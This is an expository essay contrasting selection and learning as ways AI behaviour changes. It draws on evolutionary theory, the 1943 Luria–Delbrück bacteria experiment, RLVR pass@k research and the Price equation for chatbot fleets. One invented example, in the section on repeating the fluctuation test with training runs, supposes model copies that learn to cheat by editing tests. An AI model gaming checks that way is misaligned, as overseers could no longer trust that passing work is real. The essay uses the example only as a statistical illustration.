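# Selection and learning as ways the behaviour of AI systems changes

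## What learning and selection are

Learning is change within one AI system, whose inputs or feedback adjust its parameters or memory so that it behaves differently. Selection is change in a population of systems. People or circumstances keep or copy some versions of a system more than others, so the population comes to behave differently even if no member of it has changed. The idea of selection comes from evolutionary biology and the idea of learning from psychology, and people have argued for decades about whether they are two ideas or one.

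Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives harmful answers, such as working instructions for a poison, and a month later its users no longer get them. The company may have trained the chatbot further, changing the numbers inside it until it refused such requests. Or it may have had several versions in service and withdrawn the ones that gave harmful answers. Counting harmful answers before and after isn't enough to tell which happened. The difference matters because further training could also have changed how the chatbot responds to requests unrelated to poison, whereas withdrawal leaves the remaining versions unchanged, including any faults nobody checked for. Withdrawal could also only have worked if some version already refused such requests.

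A variant is a version of a system that behaves differently from the others. A lineage is a system together with its copies and the modified versions descended from it.

### The conditions for selection

Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring are alike in how much each contributes to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he goes on to offer new formulations.

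The principles are abstract enough to cover software. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. Copying a file therefore counts as inheritance, and it is unusually faithful because the copied AI system keeps whatever the original had learned, which animals mostly cannot pass on through their genes. An AI variant's fitness is how much people copy, use or retain it relative to other variants.

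The principles don't require death or scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, selection is under way. He also describes test-tube experiments by the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA and occasional errors produced mutants. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant every 2.0. From equal starting numbers, that gives roughly 1,400 mutants for each original after 41 minutes, with both types still growing. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the variant, and unequal copying is as much a form of selection as removal is. A company that launches a thousand new copies of one chatbot version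 and ten of another has selected between them without withdrawing either.

Some choosing does not meet the three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of a kindergarten class picking among coloured candies. The children select, but this is not natural selection, because candies do not reproduce and so form no lineages. A company that tests ten finished models and ships one does much the same, at least until it builds its next model from the one it kept. So does a program that uses best-of-n, which means producing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. This is still selection in the wider sense, because some variants are kept and others are not, but without inheritance its effects cannot build up from one round to the next.

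### How a neural network learns

The language model behind a chatbot is a neural network: a very large number of simple units, with connections between them. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the standard description. Each unit multiplies every input x by a number w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

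y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The numbers w are the weights, though people often use "weights" loosely for all the adjustable numbers in the network. These numbers start at small random values, and training changes them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment of training.

Gradient-based training needs a cost C, a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to the desired output. For each weight the training program calculates the slope of the cost, that is, how much C would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves the weight a small step downhill:

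new w = w − γ × (slope of C at w)

where γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single weight and the cost C = (w − 3)². If w is 1, the cost is 4 and the slope is −4. With γ at 0.1 the new weight is 1.4 and the cost drops to 2.56. At no point did 1.4 compete with other candidate values. The calculation supplied both the direction and the size of the change.

Reinforcement learning uses less detailed feedback. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. For example, a chatbot might be able only to refuse or comply with a harmful request, with one weight w that sets the probability of refusing at p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0, it refuses half the time. Suppose it happens to refuse the first request and receives a reward of 1. A common learning rule then adds γ × reward × (1 − p) to the weight.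 With γ at 1, w rises from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of refusing rises from 50% to about 62%. A second rewarded refusal raises it to about 71%. If the chatbot had complied with the first request and received no reward, this rule would have left w unchanged.

A company could instead run a hundred chatbots that cannot learn, fifty of which always refuse and fifty of which always comply. If it withdraws twenty of the compliers and spreads requests evenly over the remaining eighty, users will get a refusal 62.5% of the time. This is almost exactly the behaviour that one reward produced in the single chatbot, but no chatbot's weights have changed.

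In-context learning is a borderline case, in which a language model changes its behaviour within a conversation because of what the user has typed, while its weights stay fixed. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, thinks this name is a mistake because he takes learning to imply a permanent update of the system. In-context learning does count under the broader definition, which includes memory, but the change lasts only as long as the conversation unless the system stores it somewhere that later sessions read.

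### Telling them apart

Learning changes a system's weights, so the system differs from its own earlier checkpoints. Pure selection leaves each surviving system as it was and changes only the proportions of different systems in the population. Developers often combine the two, for example by training a model with gradients, saving checkpoints at intervals and releasing the one that tested best.

A less obvious difference between selection and learning is whether the variation exists before the feedback arrives or is shaped by it. Gary Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, illustrates this with a locked door. Someone with ten ready-made keys can try each in turn until one opens the lock. Someone with a blank piece of brass can push it into the lock and file it to fit, guided by the marks the lock leaves. Cziko calls this second process instruction, and he counts backpropagation, the algorithm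 that calculates the slopes in gradient-based training, as an example. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the chatbot's output came before the reward, as with the ready-made keys, but the reward then altered the chatbot itself. Evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and move towards those that scored well, are harder still to classify.

A single round of selection can't produce anything that wasn't already among the variants. If none of ten keys fits a lock, choosing among them won't open the door. According to Cziko, this changes when new variants keep arising from the best of the old ones. Repeated rounds of variation and selection can then produce forms that were not in the starting population. But the process needs partial successes to select from. A thief guessing a four-digit bank code faces 10,000 possibilities, and a wrong guess rules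 out only that code. If the machine confirmed each digit separately, he would need at most forty tries. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertiliser has an easier search than the thief, because a near miss gives a nearly full crop.

On the same landscape, a network that learns by following the slope may get stuck at a point where every small step makes it perform worse, even though a much better solution lies elsewhere. Cziko's remedy is to start again from new random weights and see whether the result is better, which applies blind variation and selection to whole runs of learning. He was writing about the networks of the 1990s. Erden and Faltings explain that today's networks have far more parameters than the task needs, and that the surplus gives training more ways to avoid getting stuck, so the remedy is probably less necessary now.

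Selection and learning also differ in what happens after a failure. In selection, a failed variant disappears or becomes rarer, along with everything else it could do. In learning, the failed system stays in service and is changed in response to the failure, but the change can damage its good behaviour. Erden and Faltings point out that when engineers train a network on one task and then only on another, its performance on the first drops sharply, because nothing in the new cost function protects the old weights. Training on both tasks together, or mixing old examples in with the new, prevents most of the loss.

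### Turing, Campbell and Skinner

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed using both learning and selection to build a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect to get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because the experimenter need not rely on random mutations. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably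 think of a change that would cure it.

Learning is an inner loop within that outer loop of selection. Turing proposed building a machine in which a reward signal made the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal made them less likely. This is the basic idea of reinforcement learning, and he reported trying it on one machine without much success. He also recognised that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives at most one bit of information, or one yes-or-no answer, per signal. Twenty signals can single out one possibility among about a million, which is a lot in a guessing game but very little for conveying a poem. Turing therefore proposed giving the machine instructions in a language as well. The same limit applies to selection, since keeping one of eight variants conveys only three bits, however long the test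 took. A gradient calculation provides much more information because it yields a separate correction for every weight.

Ten years later the psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a much broader claim, that a process of blind variation and selective retention is, in words that Cziko quotes, "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". In this account, a thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, discards most and keeps the few that do. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) reviews the theory's later history and the confusion over the word "blind". Campbell never said that blind variations must be random, but he never defined "blind" precisely either. He later tried "unjustified" instead, which did not catch on. Simonton, for decades the theory's most prominent advocate among psychologists, admits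 that he himself added the idea that "blind" means "random", that this was unwarranted, and that it drew much of the criticism.

Simonton's solution is to treat foresight as a matter of degree. For any idea, let p be the probability that the person comes up with it straight away, u how useful it turns out to be, and v how far the person knew that usefulness beforehand, each between 0 and 1. He defines the idea's sightedness as p × u × v. If an engineer is certain to think of a fix at once, and it works fully, as she knew it would, its sightedness is 1. If the fix works equally well but had only an even chance of occurring to her at once (p = 0.5), and she was acting on a hunch (v = 0.5), its sightedness is 0.25. These values describe one person's thinking, and nobody can measure them exactly. But the formula shows that "blind" and "directed" are ends of a scale, and most of what AI developers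 do presumably falls between them.

Campbell's answer to the objection that real problem-solvers do not search blindly was that their guidance ultimately comes from selection. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003), which Mark Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, argues that a process can come to satisfy a requirement by luck, by selection or by prior guidance, and that any guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. Luck is not a plausible explanation for regular success, which leaves selection. The argument seems reasonable as an account of where guidance comes from, but it shows much less about how a guided process works now. People may well have arrived at gradient descent by trying and discarding other methods, but training a network with it does not involve trying and discarding networks. Cziko, who broadly agrees with Campbell,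 concedes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that produces fit must itself operate by selection.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner rejected the distinction, arguing in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that learning is a form of selection. An animal behaves in varied ways, and behaviour that has reinforcing consequences becomes more frequent. He called this the second kind of selection, with natural selection as the first and the evolution of cultures as the third. He thought it differed from the others mainly in speed, because only learning happens fast enough for an observer to watch it from moment to moment.

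Skinner's own paper contains reasons to keep asking whether learning or selection changed a chatbot, even though his view would seem to leave little point in the question. He wrote that a reinforced response is "transmitted" only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire, whereas species and cultures transmit their traits from generation to generation. Responses have no offspring, so Lewontin's third condition holds at best by analogy. Skinner also acknowledged that the physical basis of reinforcement was still unknown. In an artificial network it can be inspected, and in the two-action chatbot above it is a single number changing from 0 to 0.5. That change can be described as refusal becoming more common relative to compliance in a population of possible responses, and for some learning rules the equations of learning and selection are the same. Even under that description,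 there is still a practical question of whether the system that misbehaved is still running in changed form or has been replaced by another that never misbehaved.

### Selection and prediction

Selection is also easy to confuse with planning, because its results can look just as purposeful. According to the online essay *Optimisation*, something may be very good at reaching an outcome because predictions about how to reach it guide its behaviour, or because some process selected the behaviour for having reached the outcome in the past. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system uses predictions, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. Skinner had made the same point about eyes: a species has them because those ancestors that happened to see better were more likely to pass the variation on, not in order to see better.

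Planning and selection produce different results when circumstances change. A program that plays Connect Four by searching through possible moves will play sensibly under a new winning rule as soon as someone enters it. A network trained on one Atari game has no such rule to replace, and will probably keep making the old moves until further training changes them. An observer who mistakes a selected behaviour for a planned one is therefore likely to expect it to carry over to new situations better than it does, and to see an intention where there may be none. Someone who finds no planning in a system may make the opposite mistake, concluding that its behaviour cannot be very refined and overlooking how much trial and error went into it.

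The essay lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, which contradicts Cziko. One reader objected in the comments that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available at each moment. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of selection. The essay includes everything that works without foresight, so gradient descent counts along with evolution. Cziko requires the variants to exist before the feedback, which rules gradient descent out. Cziko's test is more useful for working out what happened to a misbehaving chatbot.

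Mixed cases are common, and the essay's example is people breeding dogs. Selection can also give rise to prediction. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, summarises Campbell as saying that knowledge that has survived earlier trials stands in for the environment, so a thinker can check a bad idea against it and reject the idea before suffering the consequences of acting on it. Turing's experimenter does this whenever he thinks of a promising change before building the machine.

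One project can combine learning, selection and planning, so its developers' label for it is a poor guide to how the system's behaviour changed. It is more useful to ask what varied, what was kept, and where the corrective information entered. If the chatbot that stopped explaining poisons changed through learning, its outputs varied, the company kept the adjusted weights, and the information entered through the updates to those weights. If the change came through selection, the versions varied, the company kept the ones that refused, and the information entered only through the decision about which to withdraw. If engineers then used the withdrawn versions' harmful answers to retrain the remaining ones, the information entered at both points, and a count of harmful answers would not show how much each had contributed.

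## Was the behaviour there before? Bacteria in 1943 and language models since 2025

From the 1920s, biologists argued over a version of this question, whether bacteria that survived a virus had been resistant before it attacked. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it bursts the cells, and the cloudy broth clears within hours. The broth often turns cloudy again later because a resistant strain has grown, and that strain's descendants usually stay resistant for many generations without further exposure to the virus. D'Herelle and many others believed that the virus had induced resistance in a few of the cells it attacked. This would be a kind of learning with inheritance, because a bacterium changed by contact with the virus would pass the change to its offspring. Gratia, Burnet and others believed that a few cells had already mutated by chance and that the virus had killed the rest,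 which would be selection.

The only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to add the virus, so nobody could check directly whether it had been resistant beforehand. A survivor's offspring would be resistant on either account. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, instead looked at how much the number of survivors varied across many separate cultures.

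### The fluctuation test

If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of survivors in similar cultures should then follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. In this distribution, the variance (the average squared distance of the counts from their mean) equals the mean.

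If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of resistant bacteria in a culture depends heavily on when the mutation happened. If a culture grows from one bacterium to 1,024 in ten doublings, a mutation in one bacterium when there are 16 leaves six doublings to go, so the culture contains 64 resistant bacteria when the virus arrives. A mutation at the last doubling produces only one. Suppose one of eight such cultures had the early mutation, two had a mutation at the last doubling and five had none. The counts are 64, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 8.25 and a variance of about 444. If exposure to the virus had instead caused the same 66 cases at random across the eight cultures, the variance would have been around 8.

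Luria came to this idea after trying to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture aged, and getting different results from one day to the next. Robert Robbins, who wrote an introduction to a 2001 reprint of the Luria and Delbrück paper, quotes Luria's recollection that the answer came to him at a faculty dance, where he watched a colleague lose dimes to a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. A mutation early in a culture's growth is like a jackpot because it leaves many resistant descendants, so the mutation account predicted the variation Luria had found.

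Luria started each culture with 50 to 500 *E. coli*, so few that it was very unlikely any was already resistant. He let them multiply to hundreds of millions or billions per cubic centimetre and spread samples on plates that he had covered with virus. Each resistant bacterium grew into a colony he could count. To check that the plating itself did not scatter the counts, he first took ten samples from a single culture. In three such checks the means were 16.7, 51.4 and 3.3 and the variances 15, 27 and 3.8, about what random sampling would give. Counts from separate cultures varied far more. The table leaves out one series that had only five cultures, and the variances it lists exclude the part due to sampling.

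| Series | Cultures | Mean resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| 10 | 8 | 23.8 | 84 |
| 11 | 10 | 62 | 3,498 |
| 15 | 10 | 26.2 | 2,178 |
| 16 | 20 | 11.35 | 694 |
| 17 | 12 | 30 | 6,620 |
| 21a | 19 | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| 22 | 100 | 10.12 | 6,270 |
| 23 | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Even in series 10, the most uniform of them, the variance is three and a half times the mean. In series 22, no resistant colonies grew in 57 of the 100 cultures, and one culture yielded more than 500 of the about 1,000 colonies in the whole series.

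The empty cultures can also be used to estimate the mutation rate without interference from jackpots. If cultures have m mutations on average, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of them should have none. In series 23, a third of the cultures (29 of 87) had none, so m is 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so Luria and Delbrück calculated a rate of roughly three mutations per billion divisions.

Luria and Delbrück cautiously concluded that something linked the resistant bacteria, because they came in groups of varying size, and that common descent was the simplest explanation. Other links are conceivable. If some cultures had for an unknown reason been in a state that made all their bacteria more likely to survive, induced resistance would also have produced uneven counts. The counts were more uneven than the mutation theory predicted in almost every series, which Luria and Delbrück thought might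 be because mutations are more common in fast-growing bacteria. One piece of evidence against the alternative is that the mutation theory also predicted well how many cultures in series 23 would have a given number of resistant bacteria, such as one, three or five. The experiment also showed only when the inherited difference arose. A bacterium that mutated before exposure to the virus might still have had to fight off an infection, and the counts would have been the same.

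### Could one do the same with training runs?

When a language model is rewarded for correct answers and then solves a problem it used to fail, its developer is in a similar position to d'Herelle. The training may have created the ability, or the model may already have had it but used it too rarely for anyone to notice.

Copying the 1943 design would not settle this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team makes 20 copies of one checkpoint and trains each separately on programming tasks, with the same rewards but different random choices. The team then gives each copy 100 test tasks and counts how often it cheats by editing the tests. Eighteen copies never cheat and two cheat 90 times each. The mean is 9 and the variance is 729, which looks like a jackpot distribution.

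Learning alone could produce these numbers. In the two-action chatbot described earlier, one lucky reward made a second more likely. Similarly, a copy that stumbles on cheating in its first hour of training will cheat more and more, while another copy may never stumble on it. This can happen without anyone keeping one copy and discarding another, and even if the checkpoint had no established habit of cheating. The Poisson comparison also fails, because it assumes that each bacterium meets the virus independently, whereas the 100 answers from one copy all come from the same weights.

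Unlike Luria, researchers can sample a language model before the training starts, as many times as their budget allows, without changing it.

### Pass@k

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code the model wrote. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base model is the model before this training.

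Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample has probability p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct) of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. In practice, researchers don't know the true success rate, so they draw n samples, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of them. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 56 of those miss both correct answers, so the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

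The same training run can raise average pass@k at k = 1 and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and nearly every later paper on the question responds to their work. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained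 version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
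| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

One-try accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries (pass@256) fell by about three points. But Reinforce++, one of six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, left pass@256 slightly higher than the base model's on both problem sets. The stronger finding is that pass@256 changed so little while pass@1 rose so much.

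Results on individual problems support the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a run of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that it hadn't. The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found it about as high as for the base model's own more typical answers, though they checked only two problems.

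A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so the base model's correct answers might have been guesses. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

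Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole curve above the base model's, at large k as well as small. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR does not.

The researchers acknowledge a limit to what such comparisons can show. If k, the number of attempts per problem, were astronomically large, a program that typed symbols at random would eventually produce every correct solution, so everything would count as already there. The question therefore makes sense only for a number of samples that someone could realistically draw. A record of no successes on one problem also does not show that the model could not have solved it, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all of 128 attempts in about 28% of cases.

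### Cases where the base model always failed

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before comes from puzzles that could not have been in its earlier training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building robot-sorting factories, by inventing a programming language for it and writing new puzzles. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and never produced a fully correct program. After training on 742 puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100.

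Ordinary RLVR made no progress on this task because its usual algorithm, GRPO, can't learn from the rewards when every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0 and the rewards don't change the weights.

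Sun and colleagues got past this by first giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 steps the model still solved less than 1% of puzzles completely, but that was enough for them to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Partial credit helped the model in the same way that digit-by-digit confirmation helped the thief guessing a bank code.

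This is a counterexample to the claim that RLVR can only make existing solutions more frequent, at least for any number of samples someone would realistically draw. The conditions were favourable, since the puzzles came from one narrow family and the reward could register partial progress. Sun and colleagues say that easier problems or weaker training set-ups mostly produce sharpening, the usual word for making existing good answers more frequent. On separate programming tasks about simulating bouncing balls, their trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution.

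Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt at longer training, and Sun and colleagues cite it as the main evidence for the optimistic side. According to them, it extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly, in particular two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They also note that such evidence tends to come from large mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to work out how a new strategy arose.

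### Problems gained and problems lost

Several papers from 2026 suggest that both sides had inferred too much from a single total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved were no longer solved, and the losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which the model had no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on problems the model already solved more often could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. This fits with the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail if, as seems likely, a model that fails a problem eight times sometimes solves it on a later try.

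A model can therefore learn something new even when its pass@256 falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that researchers report which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, along with the final score. A count of this kind for the 2025 programming comparison gives four lost and one gained, which is more informative than 23 against 20.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. It finds that RLVR barely changes the base model's internal features, so training improves performance mostly on easy problems and little on hard ones. When the model does learn to solve hard problems, it forgets how to solve easy ones. It forgets little on tasks unlike the training problems, and pass@k can rise on those tasks.

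Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a behaviour. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole chain about once in 70,000 attempts, and 256 samples have a 0.4% chance of including a success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model completes the chain on nearly 8% of attempts, and 256 samples are almost certain to include a success. The base model could already do every step but almost never produced the whole solution, so whether training sharpened an old ability or added a new one depends on whether the observer counts steps or solved problems.

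Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to produce such gains deliberately. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could do, had a teacher write structured solutions to twenty of them, trained the model on those solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the base models, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. The slight drop under ordinary RLVR agrees with the 2025 findings. The gain from their method is harder to attribute to reinforcement learning, because training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation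 extends what a model can solve.

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without starting from human-written solutions. The model reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage and 92.5% after a later one. They describe a first phase of "discovery", which widens the range of problems the model can solve, and a longer phase of "sharpening", which improves the model within that range. If this holds for other large models, a researcher who starts measuring late in training will see only the sharpening. But Tang and colleagues say the discovery phase unlocks dormant pathways, so even they do not claim that the training built the new abilities from nothing.

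Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters on GSM8K. Between the first and the last, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, which Bangera and Gupta take as evidence that the model's reasoning had not changed. They regard the pass@256 figures as proof that the knowledge was already there. That seems too strong, because others count a rise in pass@256 as evidence of expansion, and the first checkpoint came 200 steps into the training, not before it. The rise is also only about three more problems solved, since their procedure lists 128 problems for this measurement.

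### Selection among answers, learning in the model

On the evidence so far, RLVR mostly increases how often the model does what the base model already did occasionally, and it can add solutions that were out of practical reach when partial credit, better single steps or a teacher supplies a path to them. Both cases involve selection and learning. The sampled answers vary and the checker rewards the correct ones, so there is selection among answers. The resulting update changes the weights, so the model also learns, even if it learns only to give its best answer more often. The 1943 experiment distinguished selection from learning by whether the virus had changed any bacterium, and by that test neither case is selection alone, because RLVR changes the model in both.

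Selection without learning is possible here too. Someone with a perfect checker could take 256 samples from the base model for each problem and keep any correct one. On the Omni-MATH training problems this would have solved 67.2%, against 42.5% for the trained model in a single try. Bangera and Gupta cite work by Karan and Du that needed no checker and matched RLVR by resampling a base model's answers according to the probability the model gave them. Choosing among samples takes extra computation on every question, and the version with a checker works only where somebody can check the answers. Training takes a lot of computation once, but each later question then takes little. Unlike selection, training also reduced the share of those problems the model could solve in 256 tries, from 67.2% to 64.3% after 450 steps. A developer who wants the missing three points back has to return to the base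 model, if someone has kept a copy.

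## A fleet of chatbots: how much of its change is selection

A company that runs several chatbots can retrain some of them and move users from one to another in the same month. Either step can change how often users get a harmful answer. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, divides the change in the average rate of harmful answers into a part due to retraining and a part due to moving users.

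### The Price equation

In words, the change in a population's average trait is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so this term is negative when the variants with more of the trait are the less fit ones. The transmission term is the average change within lineages, with each lineage weighted by its fitness relative to the mean. In symbols:

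Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a lineage's trait, w is its fitness, Δ means "change in", and a bar or an E means the average over the original population.

Take an invented example, in which three assistants share a company's traffic and the trait is the percentage of their answers that are harmful.

| Assistant | Share of traffic before | Share after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
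|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 2% | 1.5% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9% |

The average user got a harmful answer 4.2% of the time before and 2.75% after, a fall of 1.45 percentage points. Suppose total traffic doubled over the same period, from one million conversations a month to two million. A's traffic grew from 500,000 to 1.2 million, so its fitness is 2.4. B's fitness is 2.33 and C's is 0.5, and the mean is 2. The covariance of fitness and harm is −2.2, and dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives a selection term of −1.1. Dividing by the mean removes the effect of overall growth, which did not move users between assistants.

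A quicker way to get the same number is to apply the new shares to the old rates. If no assistant had changed, the new average would have been 3.1%, which is 1.1 points below 4.2%. The remaining 0.35 points are the transmission term. Assistant A improved by half a point and now has 60% of the traffic, which contributes 0.3 points, and assistant C improved by a full point on 5% of the traffic, which contributes 0.05. So about three quarters of the improvement came from selection.

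Someone else could reasonably weight the changes within the assistants by the old shares, which gives 0.45 points (0.25 from A and 0.2 from C) and leaves 1.0 for the change in shares. The two results differ mostly because of C, which improved while its share of the traffic fell by three quarters. Its improvement can be counted for the 20% of users who had it at the start or for the 5% who still had it at the end. The Price equation uses the new shares by convention, so an analyst who reports "selection, 1.1 points" should say which weights produced the figure.

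The equation also does not identify the causes of a change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as a rearranged definition of a change in a mean, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence. The selection term is −1.1 whether C lost its users because it gave harmful answers or because it was slow and expensive to run. Likewise, the transmission term would be negative if engineers had retrained A or if A's users had stopped asking it about poisons.

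The equation also allows a population to get worse, even by the standard that selection applies. When the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, so this term can't be negative. But *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which derives the equation for AI systems that design their successors, points out that average fitness is only guaranteed to rise if mutation rates are very low. In a company's fleet, users might keep moving to the assistants they like best while each round of retraining makes every assistant a little less likeable.

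### The answer depends on the level

The split between selection and transmission depends on what the analyst counts as one member of the fleet. Suppose that A is really two versions behind one name. Each had half of A's traffic at first, and they gave harmful answers 1% and 3% of the time. Engineers retrained neither, but the company moved traffic until the safer version had three quarters of A's traffic. A's rate then falls from 2% to 1.5%, as in the table. If the analyst counts each version as a member, 1.4 points of the fleet's improvement are selection and only C's 0.05 is transmission.

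Frank shows that this works at any number of levels, because the change inside each group is itself a change in an average, to which the whole equation can be applied again. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the same method for organisations that contain both people and AI systems, with separate terms for selection between organisations, among the people in them and among the AI systems.

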